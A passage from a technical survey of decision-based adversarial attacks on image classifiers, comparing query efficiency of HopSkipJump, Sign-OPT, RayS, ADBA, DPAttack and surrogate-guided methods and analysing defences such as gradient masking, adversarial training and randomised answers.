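| 5 r* | 37,000 | 9,900 |
| 2 r* | 260,000 | 79,000 |
| 1.1 r* | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| 1.01 r* | 3.6 million | 12 million |

HopSkipJump needs about a quarter as many queries as Boundary Attack while the image is far from the source input. This is a little over twice the minimum for any label-only method. Each probe has about an even chance of success, so its answer carries nearly a full bit of information, compared with half a bit for a well-tuned Boundary Attack proposal.

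In this model the walk overtakes HopSkipJump at about 1.06 r*, a smaller distance than either attack usually reaches on a large image. By then the current image lies almost exactly in the right direction and needs only a small correction. But HopSkipJump estimates the whole normal from scratch in every iteration, and the noise in a new estimate can be larger than the correction.

HopSkipJump therefore only partly fits the description "keep only the improvements." Each iteration starts from the last adversarial image, but the attacker uses the probes only to estimate a direction and never keeps one as the new image, however well it did. The larger steps don't have to be improvements either. The published algorithm checks that each step is still adversarial, but not whether the search that follows ends closer to the source input than before. An unlucky estimate can make the perturbation longer,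 and the attack continues from there.

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still uses HopSkipJump's average of signed probes, but draws the probes in a compressed representation of images. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* points out that methods of this kind still need a substantial number of queries to estimate the normal. HopSkipJump also discards each estimate after a single step, which wastes some of the information from its queries. Rahmati and colleagues suggest carrying earlier estimates forward, with more weight on recent ones.

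## Later methods that need fewer queries

On a flat boundary that could face any direction, HopSkipJump uses a little over twice the minimum number of queries possible for any label-only method. Using the answers better can therefore save at most slightly more than half of the queries. Saving more requires knowing in advance which directions a network is likely to be sensitive to, or accepting a larger perturbation.

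### Searching over directions

The Opt attack, one of the methods HopSkipJump beat in the tests above, searches over directions instead of images. For a direction θ from the source input x₀, let

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which φ(x₀ + λ × θ/‖θ‖) = +1.

For each direction, g is the distance to the boundary along the ray in that direction, or infinity if the ray never reaches a success. The smallest value of g over all directions is r*. The label changes abruptly at the boundary, but g usually changes smoothly as the ray turns, so the attacker can try to reduce g by following its slope.

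Measuring g takes several queries, because the attacker has to find the crossing by repeatedly halving an interval. Rossi (2022), in *DeltaBound Attack*, puts the number at four to eight for a good approximation. The Opt attack has to make these queries every time it compares the distances along two neighbouring rays.

Its successor, Sign-OPT, uses a single query to test only which of two rays is shorter. The attacker already knows g(θ) for the current direction, so they submit the image at that distance along the new ray. A wrong label means the new ray has already crossed the boundary, so it is shorter. The attacker repeats this for about 200 random directions and adds them up, each with a plus or minus sign set by the answer, much as HopSkipJump does with its probes.

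In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that with q mutually perpendicular random directions, this estimate has an average cosine of about √(2q/(πd)) with the true gradient of g, the same as for HopSkipJump with q probes. For 200 directions and a 224 by 224 image, that is 0.029. Searching over rays therefore doesn't make the individual answers more informative.

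In DeltaBound, Rossi applies the one-query comparison to a random walk. Each step adds a small random vector to the best direction so far and tests the result at slightly less than the best distance, about 97.5% of it at the start. A failed test uses one query, and the attack searches for the exact boundary crossing only after a success. Like the Boundary Attack, DeltaBound keeps only improvements, but it applies this rule to directions.

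ARS-OPT, from December 2025, reuses past estimates instead of discarding each one after a single step. The attacker keeps the current direction and a second one that accumulates past updates. In each round, they blend the two into a "lookahead" direction, estimate the slope there, and use it to update both. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, which introduced ARS-OPT, proves that an idealised version closes the gap to the minimum at a rate of 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, but g depends only on the direction of θ, not its length, and such a function can't be convex unless it is constant. The proof therefore motivates the method more than it guarantees this rate.

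After 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT's average perturbation was 27% smaller than Sign-OPT's against a Swin Transformer but 6% larger against Inception-v4.

### Flipping signs

The search can be simpler if the attacker measures perturbations by L-infinity distance. Every value may move by the same amount r, so a direction is a list of d plus and minus signs. RayS starts with all plus signs, flips the signs in one half of the list, and keeps the flip if the boundary is closer in the new direction. It then does the same with the other half, then with quarters, eighths and so on.

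For example, suppose an image has four values, the margin S is −0.7 at the source input, and S changes linearly with gradient (3, 1, −2, −1). With all plus signs, the gradient's components add up to 1, so the attacker reaches the boundary at r = 0.7. Flipping the last two signs raises the total to 7 and reduces r to 0.1, the smallest possible value.

If the same components are in the order (3, −2, 1, −1), the total is again 1. Flipping the second half leaves it at 1, and flipping the first half makes it −1, which leads away from the boundary. The attacker has to flip values individually to find the two signs that need flipping.

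RayS measures each new distance to within about 0.001, which takes about 10 queries. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compares two flips without measuring either distance. It submits both candidates at the same trial distance. If only one gets a wrong label, that one is better. If both do, the method shortens the trial distance and tries again, and if neither does, it lengthens it. When the trial distance is the median of the boundary's likely distances, the two answers differ half the time, so a comparison takes two rounds on average, or four queries.

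| What the attacker finds out | Approximate queries |
|---|---|
| The distances along two new rays, each to within 0.001 | 20 |
| Which of two new rays is shorter | 4 |
| Whether one new ray is shorter than a known distance | 1 |

Wang and colleagues measured averages of 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison on six ImageNet networks. These averages include comparisons that ended after two queries because neither flip improved on the current distance. Against ResNet-50, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, the attack used a median of 273 queries, compared with 721 for RayS, and both attacks succeeded on about 99% of images.

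### What sign-flipping approximates

In the four-value example, the best list of signs is the list of the gradient's own signs. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, from January 2026, builds a theory of RayS on this observation. One theorem concerns sign lists drawn at random. With probability at least 1 − p, at least one of N lists has a cosine of ζ or more with the gradient, provided that

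N ≥ ln(1/p) × exp(C × d × ζ²)

for some constant C of at least 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, a cosine of 0.1 and even odds, setting C to 1 gives 1.5 × 10^13 lists. (The paper prints 1.5^13.)

That many lists would be more than enough. The Gaussian approximation used earlier for random directions puts the number needed at about 46 million for CIFAR-10 and more than 10^328 for a 224 by 224 image. The theorem, as stated, also can't hold for every gradient. If only one component of the gradient is non-zero, every list of signs has a cosine with it of exactly plus or minus 1/√d, or 0.018 in size for CIFAR-10, however many lists the attacker draws.

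A second theorem covers the version of RayS that flips blocks. Count the signs in the final list that match the gradient's, and subtract those that don't. The result is at least

(‖w‖₁ / w_max) × (1 − ϖ),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, w_max is an upper limit on any one of them, and ϖ is the accumulated relative error from flipping blocks other than the most useful ones. If those errors add up to 1 or more, the theorem guarantees nothing. And even a perfect match only reproduces the direction of FGSM, the simplest of the white-box attacks that Brendel and colleagues tested.

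The paper also introduces DPAttack, which changes RayS in two ways. First, the attacker starts with a patterned list of signs instead of all pluses. To build the list, which takes no queries, the attacker cuts the source image into small square blocks, measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies from block to block, draws noise with the same profile, and keeps only the noise's signs. On ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary along this first direction was 0.069, compared with 0.53 for RayS's starting direction and 0.34 for ADBA's. Second, the attacker flips each run of equal signs as a unit, which reduces 150,528 values to between about 6,000 and 20,000 groups.

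The table gives the percentage of 200 test images on which each attack succeeded within an L-infinity distance of 0.05. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, labelled photographs from the ObjectNet collection.

| Query limit | RayS, ResNet-50 | ADBA, ResNet-50 | DPAttack, ResNet-50 | RayS, CLIP | ADBA, CLIP | DPAttack, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 39.5 |
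| 100 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 66.0 | 13.0 | 20.5 | 50.0 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 92.0 | 38.0 | 49.5 | 67.5 |
| 1,000 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| 3,000 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 82.5 | 88.5 |

DPAttack's advantage is largest when very few queries are allowed. A version with a fixed block size succeeded on 20.5% of the ResNet-50 images within five queries. Five yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 32 different final images, so those successes are due almost entirely to the starting pattern. With 3,000 queries, the three attacks have similar success rates on ResNet-50, and a difference of one or two percentage points on 200 images could easily be chance.

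The distance limit matters too. HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 0.007 in the original tests, so a limit of 0.05 is at least seven times the minimum for a typical image there. That leaves a lot of room for a good first guess.

### Using the shape of the boundary

Other attacks save queries by assuming that the boundary is flat near the source input. GeoDA estimates the boundary's normal and moves from the source in that direction. SurFree searches one random plane after another for the best point in each, without estimating the normal.

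Let D be the distance from the source x₀ to the current boundary point x, u the unit vector from x₀ towards x, and v a random unit vector perpendicular to u. If the boundary is flat, it cuts the plane through x₀ spanned by u and v in a straight line through x. The point on this line closest to x₀ is the foot of the perpendicular from x₀.

Lines from the foot to x₀ and to x meet at a right angle, so by Thales' theorem the foot lies on the circle whose diameter runs from x₀ to x. The attacker can ignore the rest of the plane and search only the points

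p(α) = x₀ + D cos α × (cos α × u + sin α × v),

which are at distance D cos α from the source. If the boundary's normal has components n_u and n_v along u and v, the circle meets the boundary again where tan α = n_v/n_u. Since D = r*/n_u on a flat boundary, the distance at that point is

r* / √(n_u² + n_v²).

In the two-value example used for the Boundary Attack, the attacker starts at (4, 3) and r* is 3. The normal's components are 0.6 and 0.8, so the distance after one search is 3/1 = 3, which is the true minimum.

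With more dimensions, one plane contains only a small component of the normal. Each new random direction adds about 1/d to the sum under the square root, so k planes bring the attacker to a distance of about √(d/k) × r*. If each plane takes c queries, T queries bring the attacker to a distance of about √(c × d/T) × r*. The corresponding formulas for a distant starting point replace c with about 6 for the Boundary Attack's walk and about 1.6 for HopSkipJump.

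SurFree therefore outperforms the walk if it finishes a plane in fewer than six queries, but it could hardly finish one in fewer than 1.6. In the December 2025 tests, on both networks, SurFree's average distance was shorter than HopSkipJump's after 2,000 queries but longer after 10,000. Its advantage at 2,000 queries may come partly from its preference for low-frequency directions, which Rossi counts among the method's main contributions.

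CGBA (curvature-aware geometric black-box attack) uses the same semicircle but chooses v from an estimate of the normal. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* points out that the search always meets the boundary, however curved the boundary is. One end of the semicircle, x, is adversarial and the other is the source input, so the label must change somewhere in between. Every point after x is also closer to the source than x is.

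On a flat boundary, the semicircle search gains almost nothing over HopSkipJump's simpler rule for choosing a step length. In the worked example that began at 10 r*, HopSkipJump's step brought the attacker to 9.43 r*, which is also the distance of the best point in the plane. The semicircle should help more where the boundary curves or the standard step length is poorly chosen.

### Searching fewer dimensions

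QEBA, the attack by Li and colleagues, keeps HopSkipJump's estimator but draws the probes from a subspace. For example, the attacker can draw noise for a 56 by 56 picture and enlarge it to full size, which leaves 9,408 free values instead of 150,528.

Suppose the subspace has m dimensions and captures a share s of the normal's squared length. Within it the estimator behaves as if the image had only m values, so the cosine with the full normal is about

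√s × √(2B/(πm))

for B probes, as long as B is well below m. Equal accuracy then takes a fraction m/(s × d) of the probes that the full space would need. A random subspace captures s = m/d, which makes the fraction exactly 1, so it saves nothing. If the 56 by 56 subspace captured half of the squared length, the attacker would need one eighth of the probes. In return, the closest point they could reach on a flat boundary would be at r*/√s, or about 1.4 r*.

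There is some reason to expect smooth patterns to capture a disproportionately large part of the gradient. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that found similar gradients at neighbouring pixels. Such a gradient consists largely of low frequencies.

The December 2025 tests included ARS-OPT both with and without a subspace, so it appears twice in the table. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, at 299 by 299 pixels for Inception-v4 and 224 by 224 for the Swin Transformer. The table gives mean L2 distances.

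| Attack | Subspace? | Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | No | 44.5 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| GeoDA | No | 20.1 | 9.7 | 19.1 | – | – |
| SurFree | No | 38.5 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 23.2 | 18.7 |
| Sign-OPT | No | 48.2 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 16.3 | 20.0 |
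| ARS-OPT | No | 46.6 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| QEBA | Yes | 16.5 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| CGBA-H | Yes | 15.1 | 4.1 | 7.8 | 11.6 | 10.8 |
| ARS-OPT | Yes | 25.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 3.8 |

The subspace matters more than the search method. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, QEBA's distance after 10,000 queries is less than a third of HopSkipJump's, though both use the same estimator. The gain is smaller on the Swin Transformer, where QEBA's distance is two thirds of HopSkipJump's. CGBA-H, the variant of CGBA for targeted attacks, adds the semicircle search but does no better than QEBA in most comparisons.

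Shukla and colleagues went much further, to 972 dimensions and fewer than 1,000 queries. They use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and then queries the point with the greatest expected improvement. But every failed query in their set-up returns the same value, −1, and the first success ends the attack. The results therefore don't show how close a failed query came to succeeding, and the search can only move away from points that have already failed.

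This search retains no progress between guesses, but it still found adversarial images. In a small subspace with a generous distance limit, such images are common enough for a well-spread set of guesses to hit one.

Low frequencies don't always help. In Rossi's tests on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, switching from plain Gaussian noise to filtered noise left the average distance at 0.79, although the filter kept most of the frequencies. Measurements in the January 2026 paper also contradict the idea that gradients vary smoothly across an image. Among the largest 2% of a gradient's components, the sign changed at almost every pixel in convolutional networks and about every two pixels in vision transformers. A coarse pattern misses those components, so a subspace that speeds up the early search may hinder it later.

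### Borrowing knowledge from elsewhere

The attacks that need the fewest queries no longer rely only on accept-or-reject answers. They also use other models, or extra images and assumptions about what networks respond to. Their query counts don't include the effort of obtaining this extra information.

Biased sampling, introduced by Brunner and colleagues, was an early way to reduce the number of queries the Boundary Attack needs. They drew the attack's random steps from low-frequency noise and concentrated them where the current image differed most from the source, neither of which requires another model. They also tilted the steps towards the gradient of a surrogate model.

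Ma and colleagues worked out how much weight to give a surrogate. Their attack, Prior-OPT, first finds where the current ray meets the surrogate's boundary, which requires no queries to the target. The gradient of the surrogate's margin at that point gives a candidate direction for improving the ray. The attacker then measures how the distance to the target's boundary changes along this direction and along a single combined estimate from random directions, and weights the two accordingly.

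If the surrogate's direction has cosine a with the true gradient and the attacker also uses q − 1 random directions, the average squared cosine of the result is

a² + (1 − a²) × (2(q − 2)/π + 1)/(d − 1).

With a = 0.1 and q = 200 on a 224 by 224 image, the surrogate raises the typical cosine from 0.029 to 0.104. Without it, reaching 0.104 would take a batch of about 2,600 random probes. So even a surrogate that approximates the target poorly can save most of the queries.

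The surrogate's direction needs careful weighting. Prior-Sign-OPT, a simpler variant, gives it the same weight as every other direction. On a 32 by 32 colour image with 200 directions, this helps only if a is between about 0.014 and 0.611. A very good surrogate makes the estimate worse than having no surrogate, because the other 199 directions are then nearly useless but together outweigh the surrogate's.

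Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. Against Inception-v4, the mean L2 distance after 2,000 queries was 48.2 for Sign-OPT, 18.1 for Prior-OPT with one surrogate and 13.4 with two. Against ResNet-101, using five surrogates reduced the distance after 10,000 queries from 4.75 to 1.61.

A badly matched surrogate can make the attack worse. When the target was a vision transformer and the surrogate a ResNet-50, Prior-OPT did worse than Sign-OPT from 5,000 queries onwards, with a final distance of 5.2 against 4.6. Adding ConViT, a transformer with some convolutional features, as a second surrogate reduced Prior-OPT's final distance to 3.6. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with two surrogates also did slightly worse than Sign-OPT, with a distance of 18.0 against 16.3 after 20,000 queries.

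PARS-OPT combines the surrogate directions with ARS-OPT's lookahead. The December 2025 tests compared it with earlier methods against a CLIP model, with a limit of 10,000 queries. An attack succeeded only if its typical change was at most eight brightness steps per value. Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images and ARS-OPT on 30.7%. Most of the improvement came from using two surrogates, with which Prior-OPT succeeded on 73.4% and PARS-OPT on 78.8%.

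Targeted attacks have gained more from better starting points. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, begin with a photograph that already has the target label, as earlier attacks do. They detect its edges and blend the smooth areas towards the source image while leaving the edges mostly unchanged, on the theory that edges matter a lot for keeping the label. They then repeat this in small patches until 25 attempts in a row bring no improvement.

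In tests on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images and four networks, this method took an average of 251 queries to cut the distance to the source image by 60%. The next fastest attack, which learns from its query history, took 845. On ResNet-50, the median distance after 1,000 queries was 41 for this method and 52 for the other attack. By 5,000 queries, after this method had switched to CGBA-H for the fine adjustments, both had a median distance of about 18.

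*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) finds a starting direction for targeted L-infinity attacks. Most lists of signs never lead to the target label at any distance, so a ray search has nothing to improve. *GuidedRay* takes an image that has the target label, subtracts the source image from it, and uses the signs of the differences as the direction.

The experiment used 5,000 source images per dataset and tried 200 distances along each ray. On ImageNet with a DenseNet-121, 10.1% of directions from target-label pictures reached the target label, compared with 0.5% of directions from other pictures. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, the figures were 38.7% and 21.5%.

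If the draws were independent, the ImageNet rates would mean that finding a usable direction takes about 10 candidates on average instead of about 190. GuidedRay therefore generates many varied candidates, tests each with one query, and passes the first that works to RayS's search. This combines best-of-N sampling with a search that keeps each improvement. Among the six attacks compared, GuidedRay had the highest success rate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet at limits of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries.

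### How many queries current attacks need

These results don't establish a ranking. In DPAttack's results, an attack counts as a success when no value changes by more than 0.05. If every value of a 224 by 224 image changes by that much, the L2 distance is 19.4, well above the eight-step limit of 12.3 for that image size. Swaminathan and Akgün report relative reductions in distance. A 60% reduction from a typical starting distance of about 90 still leaves a change of about 24 brightness steps per value. Some papers report means and others medians, and the 299 by 299 images have larger L2 distances for the same change per value.

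Results for the baseline attack, HopSkipJump, also vary between papers. Chen and colleagues reported a median targeted distance of 10.95 on ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries, while Swaminathan and Akgün reported 79.6. In tests by Wang and colleagues, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 12.7% of ResNet-50 images within an L-infinity distance of 0.05 after up to 10,000 queries, which is hard to reconcile with the median of 0.007 after 20,000 queries in the original tests. Differences in settings or in the version of the attack probably explain much of this, so a large improvement over HopSkipJump in one of these papers is weak evidence of progress.

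Researchers haven't settled on a single successor. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (November 2026) still uses three decision-based attacks, ADBA, RayS and SurFree, and cites success with few queries as a reason for choosing ADBA and SurFree.

For an untargeted attack on an undefended ImageNet network with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the best current methods need about 40 queries for a typical image and at most about 1,000 for nearly every image. Against CLIP, which is harder to attack, DPAttack succeeded within 100 queries on half of the ObjectNet images and within 6,000 on 92.5%.

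Smaller perturbations require far more queries. Reaching a mean L2 distance of about 4, or two to three brightness steps per value, takes around 10,000 queries with labels alone and roughly 4,000 to 8,000 with two suitable surrogates. Targeted attacks that use only labels need about 20,000 queries to reach distances between 4 and 7. Even these perturbations are probably many times r*, judging by DeepFool's results. The flat-boundary formulas imply that getting close to r* with labels alone still takes about a million queries.

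## What defences do to the search

All the query counts so far are for networks that have errors very close to the source input and return their actual decision for every query. A defender can try to change either condition, or limit how many answers the attacker gets. Only a defence that moves the decision boundary farther from the input removes nearby errors. The others leave those errors in place and at best make them harder to find.

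| Defence | What changes for a label-only attacker | What happens to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the gradient | Nothing | Stays where it was |
| Adversarial training | The minimum distance, r* | Moves farther away |
| Randomised answers | How reliable each answer is | Stays roughly where it was |
| Scrambling or withholding answers near the boundary | How much the most useful queries reveal | Stays in the network, but the defender no longer reports it reliably |
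| Detecting similar queries | How many answers the attacker gets | Stays where it was |

### Hiding the gradient

Gradient masking means that a white-box attacker computes a zero or misleading gradient even though the classifier still has errors nearby. It can happen by accident, as in the ballot-reading networks that *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes. After training, these networks were often completely certain of one of two labels, and because computers store numbers with limited precision, the gradient came out as zero. Changing the attack's loss function can solve the problem.

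The best-known deliberate case is defensive distillation. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. A function called softmax then turns the logits into confidence scores. With a temperature T, the confidence in label i is

exp(yᵢ/T) / [exp(y₁/T) + exp(y₂/T) + …],

where yᵢ is the logit for label i. A high temperature spreads the confidence more evenly. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's confidence scores at that temperature, and then uses the second network with T set to 1.

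Suppose the temperature T is 100 during training and the highest logit leads the next by 500. At T = 100, the runner-up gets a confidence of about 0.7%. At T = 1, it gets about 10^−217, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient of the usual loss function also becomes zero. But dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which one is largest, so lowering the temperature changes neither the labels nor the decision boundary.

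According to Brendel and colleagues, defensive distillation cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but the rate returned to almost 100% when attackers used the gradient of the logits instead. The Boundary Attack needs no such change because it doesn't use gradients. The table gives its scores on ordinary and distilled networks, measured as before by median squared distance per value.

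| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10^−2 | Fails | 2.5 × 10^−5 | Fails |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10^−3 | 4.2 × 10^−3 | 5.6 × 10^−6 | 1.3 × 10^−5 |

The typical perturbation was 8% longer on the distilled MNIST network and 52% longer on the distilled CIFAR-10 network. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes fairly similar, which describes MNIST better than CIFAR-10. Training a second network may have moved the boundary a little. The typical change on CIFAR-10 was still less than one brightness step.

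Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on a distilled MNIST network. It succeeded within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. On their undefended MNIST network, the median untargeted distance after 1,000 queries was 0.235, so an attacker could expect roughly the same 86% success rate without the defence.

The random forest that classifies black-and-white digits also has no useful gradient, and the distance to its errors depends on the brightness threshold that separates black from white. With a threshold of 0.1, HopSkipJump found errors within an L2 distance of 3 from the original on about 96% of images, using 1,000 queries. With a threshold of 0.5, it took 25,000 queries to do this on 99% of images. The higher threshold makes the attack harder because more than 91% of MNIST pixels are within 0.1 of pure black or pure white, and each of these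 has to change by at least 0.4 to cross it.

### Testing whether a defence is real

A white-box attacker knows everything a label-only attacker knows, and more. If a label-only attack finds smaller perturbations than a gradient attack, the gradient attack isn't working properly, and gradient masking is a likely reason. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend HopSkipJump as a first test for new defences.

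Evaluators still use black-box attacks in this way. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct each image before classifying it, to try to remove the perturbation. One, based on the Hyperprior compression model, did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defence but failed against black-box attacks. Another, designed to produce realistic reconstructions, resisted all the attacks. The attack using that defence's true gradients was usually the strongest or close to it, as expected if the defence doesn't obscure its gradients.

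Masking can also interfere with attacks that use confidence scores. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested classifiers for phishing links and network intrusions, measuring average accuracy as the permitted change grew from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. On phishing links, an XGBoost model averaged 0.980 under ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time very slightly. Its accuracy without an attack was 0.981. Square Attack, which makes larger random changes and keeps those that help, reduced the average to 0.362.

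XGBoost adds up the outputs of many decision trees, so its scores change in jumps and stay constant in between. A tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the score, and ZOO then has no slope to follow. In a separate test, increasing the steps from 20 to 200 made no difference. Square Attack used 150 queries, far fewer than ZOO. Neither attack is decision-based, but the comparison shows how a random search that keeps its improvements can succeed where estimating a gradient fails. Rajhans and Khawarev also included HopSkipJump among their five attacks.

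A failed attack is harder to interpret than one that finds an error, because it shows only that one search found none within a particular number of queries. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that HopSkipJump succeeded against its malware detector in 18.7% of cases, compared with 31% to 37% for gradient attacks, and presents this as a sign of genuine robustness. Gradient attacks should do better when the gradient isn't masked. But HopSkipJump had at most 3,000 queries per sample, and with so few it might have done worse than the gradient attacks even if some of the gradient was masked.

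### Moving the boundary away

In adversarial training, the defender generates adversarial examples while training the network and teaches it to label them correctly. Chen and colleagues attacked a publicly available MNIST network trained this way. With 50,000 queries and a maximum L-infinity distance of 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images. The Basic Iterative Method, which takes many small FGSM steps, succeeded on 7.4%.

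On the undefended network, 20,000 queries were enough to make half of the images fail within a distance of 0.136. On the adversarially trained network, 89% of images resisted changes more than twice as large, even under a stronger search. HopSkipJump doesn't rely on the network's gradients, so gradient masking can't explain this difference, and adversarial training does push most of the boundary outwards.

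Robust training may also mask some gradients. Brendel and colleagues note that many such methods create a sharp-edged plateau around each image, where the scores hardly change. This could be why a label-only attack did better than a gradient attack with full access to the model. The difference is small, though, and HopSkipJump's result was close to that of the best white-box attacks at the time.

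Under the flat-boundary formula for L2 distance, the number of queries an attack needs rises as r* approaches the largest distance the attacker can accept. If that limit is 10 r* on a 224 by 224 image, HopSkipJump needs about 2,400 queries. If training moves the boundary five times farther away, the same limit is only twice the new r*, and the attacker needs about 79,000. If training moves it more than ten times farther away, no number of queries is enough.

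### Randomising the answers

Some defenders add noise to the input, crop it at random or switch off random parts of the network, so that the same image can get different labels on different queries. This makes the label, the only information a decision-based attack receives, less reliable. How much this hinders an attack depends on how the attack uses the labels.

Wrong answers do the most harm during the search for a boundary crossing. HopSkipJump finds the crossing by repeatedly halving an interval, which takes about 26 queries for a 224 by 224 image. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 26 are right is only 26%. Early mistakes are the most damaging, because the attacker discards the half that contains the boundary and never returns to it. The search then ends far from the boundary, where nearly all the probes get the same answer.

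Wrong answers affect the direction estimate much less, because it averages many answers. If each answer is wrong with probability ν, the useful part of the average is multiplied by 1 − 2ν. The attacker can make up for this with 1/(1 − 2ν)² times as many probes, which is 23% more at an error rate of 5% and 56% more at 10%.

Noise is a bigger problem for the Boundary Attack because it keeps every proposal that appears to succeed. A false rejection wastes one query, but after a false acceptance the walk continues from an image that isn't adversarial. In the flat-boundary calculation, about one proposal in nine truly succeeds when the step sizes are well chosen. If 5% of the answers are wrong, more than a quarter of the accepted proposals are failures. Each false acceptance brings the image closer to the source input, where true successes are rarer, so further acceptances are even more likely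 to be false.

Chen and colleagues encountered the search problem when they attacked region-based classification, a defence that samples points from a small box around the input, classifies each one and returns the majority label. The answer rarely varies far from the boundary, where the vote is nearly unanimous, but it becomes unstable near the boundary, where the vote is close. They stopped the search earlier, at 1% of the line's length, and HopSkipJump then succeeded on 82% of images within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 and 93% within an L2 distance of 3, using 2,000 queries. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box attack designed for this kind of defence.

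Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the effect of noise by replacing some of an MNIST classifier's labels with random ones. The table gives the median size of the resulting perturbations.

| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, best of three votes | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Wrong answers to one query in 20 made HopSkipJump's perturbations almost four times as large. Sending each query three times and taking the majority answer helped a lot, because it reduces an error rate of 5% to about 0.7% and one of 10% to about 2.8%. But it wastes queries, since most don't need repeating. The voting version used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump in every row.

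PopSkipJump changes how the attacker searches the line. The attacker starts with a range of possible boundary positions, noise levels and widths for the zone where answers are mixed. At each step, the attacker queries the point expected to reveal the most about these unknowns and uses the answer to update their probabilities. A wrong answer makes the true position look less likely but doesn't rule it out. Once the attacker has an estimate of the noise, a formula gives the number of probes needed to match the accuracy HopSkipJump would have without noise. The search ends when further queries would save no more than an equal number of probes. If the classifier is consistent, the method becomes almost the same as HopSkipJump.

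Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested PopSkipJump on several published defences that randomise the classifier's answers. PopSkipJump found perturbations as small as those HopSkipJump found on the same networks without the defence, so the randomness provided almost no extra robustness.

We can put a price on random errors by counting bits, as for the earlier limits on query numbers. An answer that is wrong with probability ν carries at most

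1 + ν log₂ ν + (1 − ν) log₂(1 − ν)

bits. This is 0.71 bits at an error rate of 5% and 0.53 bits at 10%, so the minimum number of queries rises by factors of only 1.4 and 1.9. At 45% it rises by a factor of about 140, but a classifier that gave wrong answers 45% of the time would be useless to everyone else. A defender who wants that much noise has to apply it only where honest users rarely go.

### Scrambling answers near the boundary

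Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add noise only when the classifier is unsure. If the highest confidence score is below a threshold θ, the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each score and returns the label with the highest noisy score. Honest users mostly send clear images, which get high confidence scores, while decision-based attackers need queries near the boundary.

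In targeted attacks on ImageNet networks with σ = 0.1, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT succeeded every time without the defence. A threshold of θ = 0.1 reduced their success rates to 0%, 34% and 14%, and θ = 0.3 reduced all three to 0%. On MNIST, a threshold of 0.7 reduced them to 9%, 7% and 0%.

If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each of 1,000 label scores, the largest noise value is typically about 0.32. When the highest score is below 0.3, noise of that size is often enough to put an arbitrary label on top. A targeted attacker near the boundary may therefore see neither the original label nor the target, and learn almost nothing from the query.

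With θ = 0.3, honest users lost between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on the ImageNet networks. With θ above 0.6, the loss approached 5 points. The MNIST network and the better of two CIFAR-10 networks lost almost no accuracy. These averages include users with clear photographs, who notice no change, and users with blurred or unusual ones, who may get a label that has nothing to do with the picture.

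A threshold of 0.3 also leaves part of the boundary without noise, because two labels can tie at almost 0.5 each. This may be one reason the defence did worse in some untargeted tests against attacks that see confidence scores. With θ = 0.3, SimBA still succeeded on 96% of ImageNet images, and Square Attack on 38%. Raising θ to 0.4 stopped SimBA completely but lowered Square Attack's success rate only to 30%.

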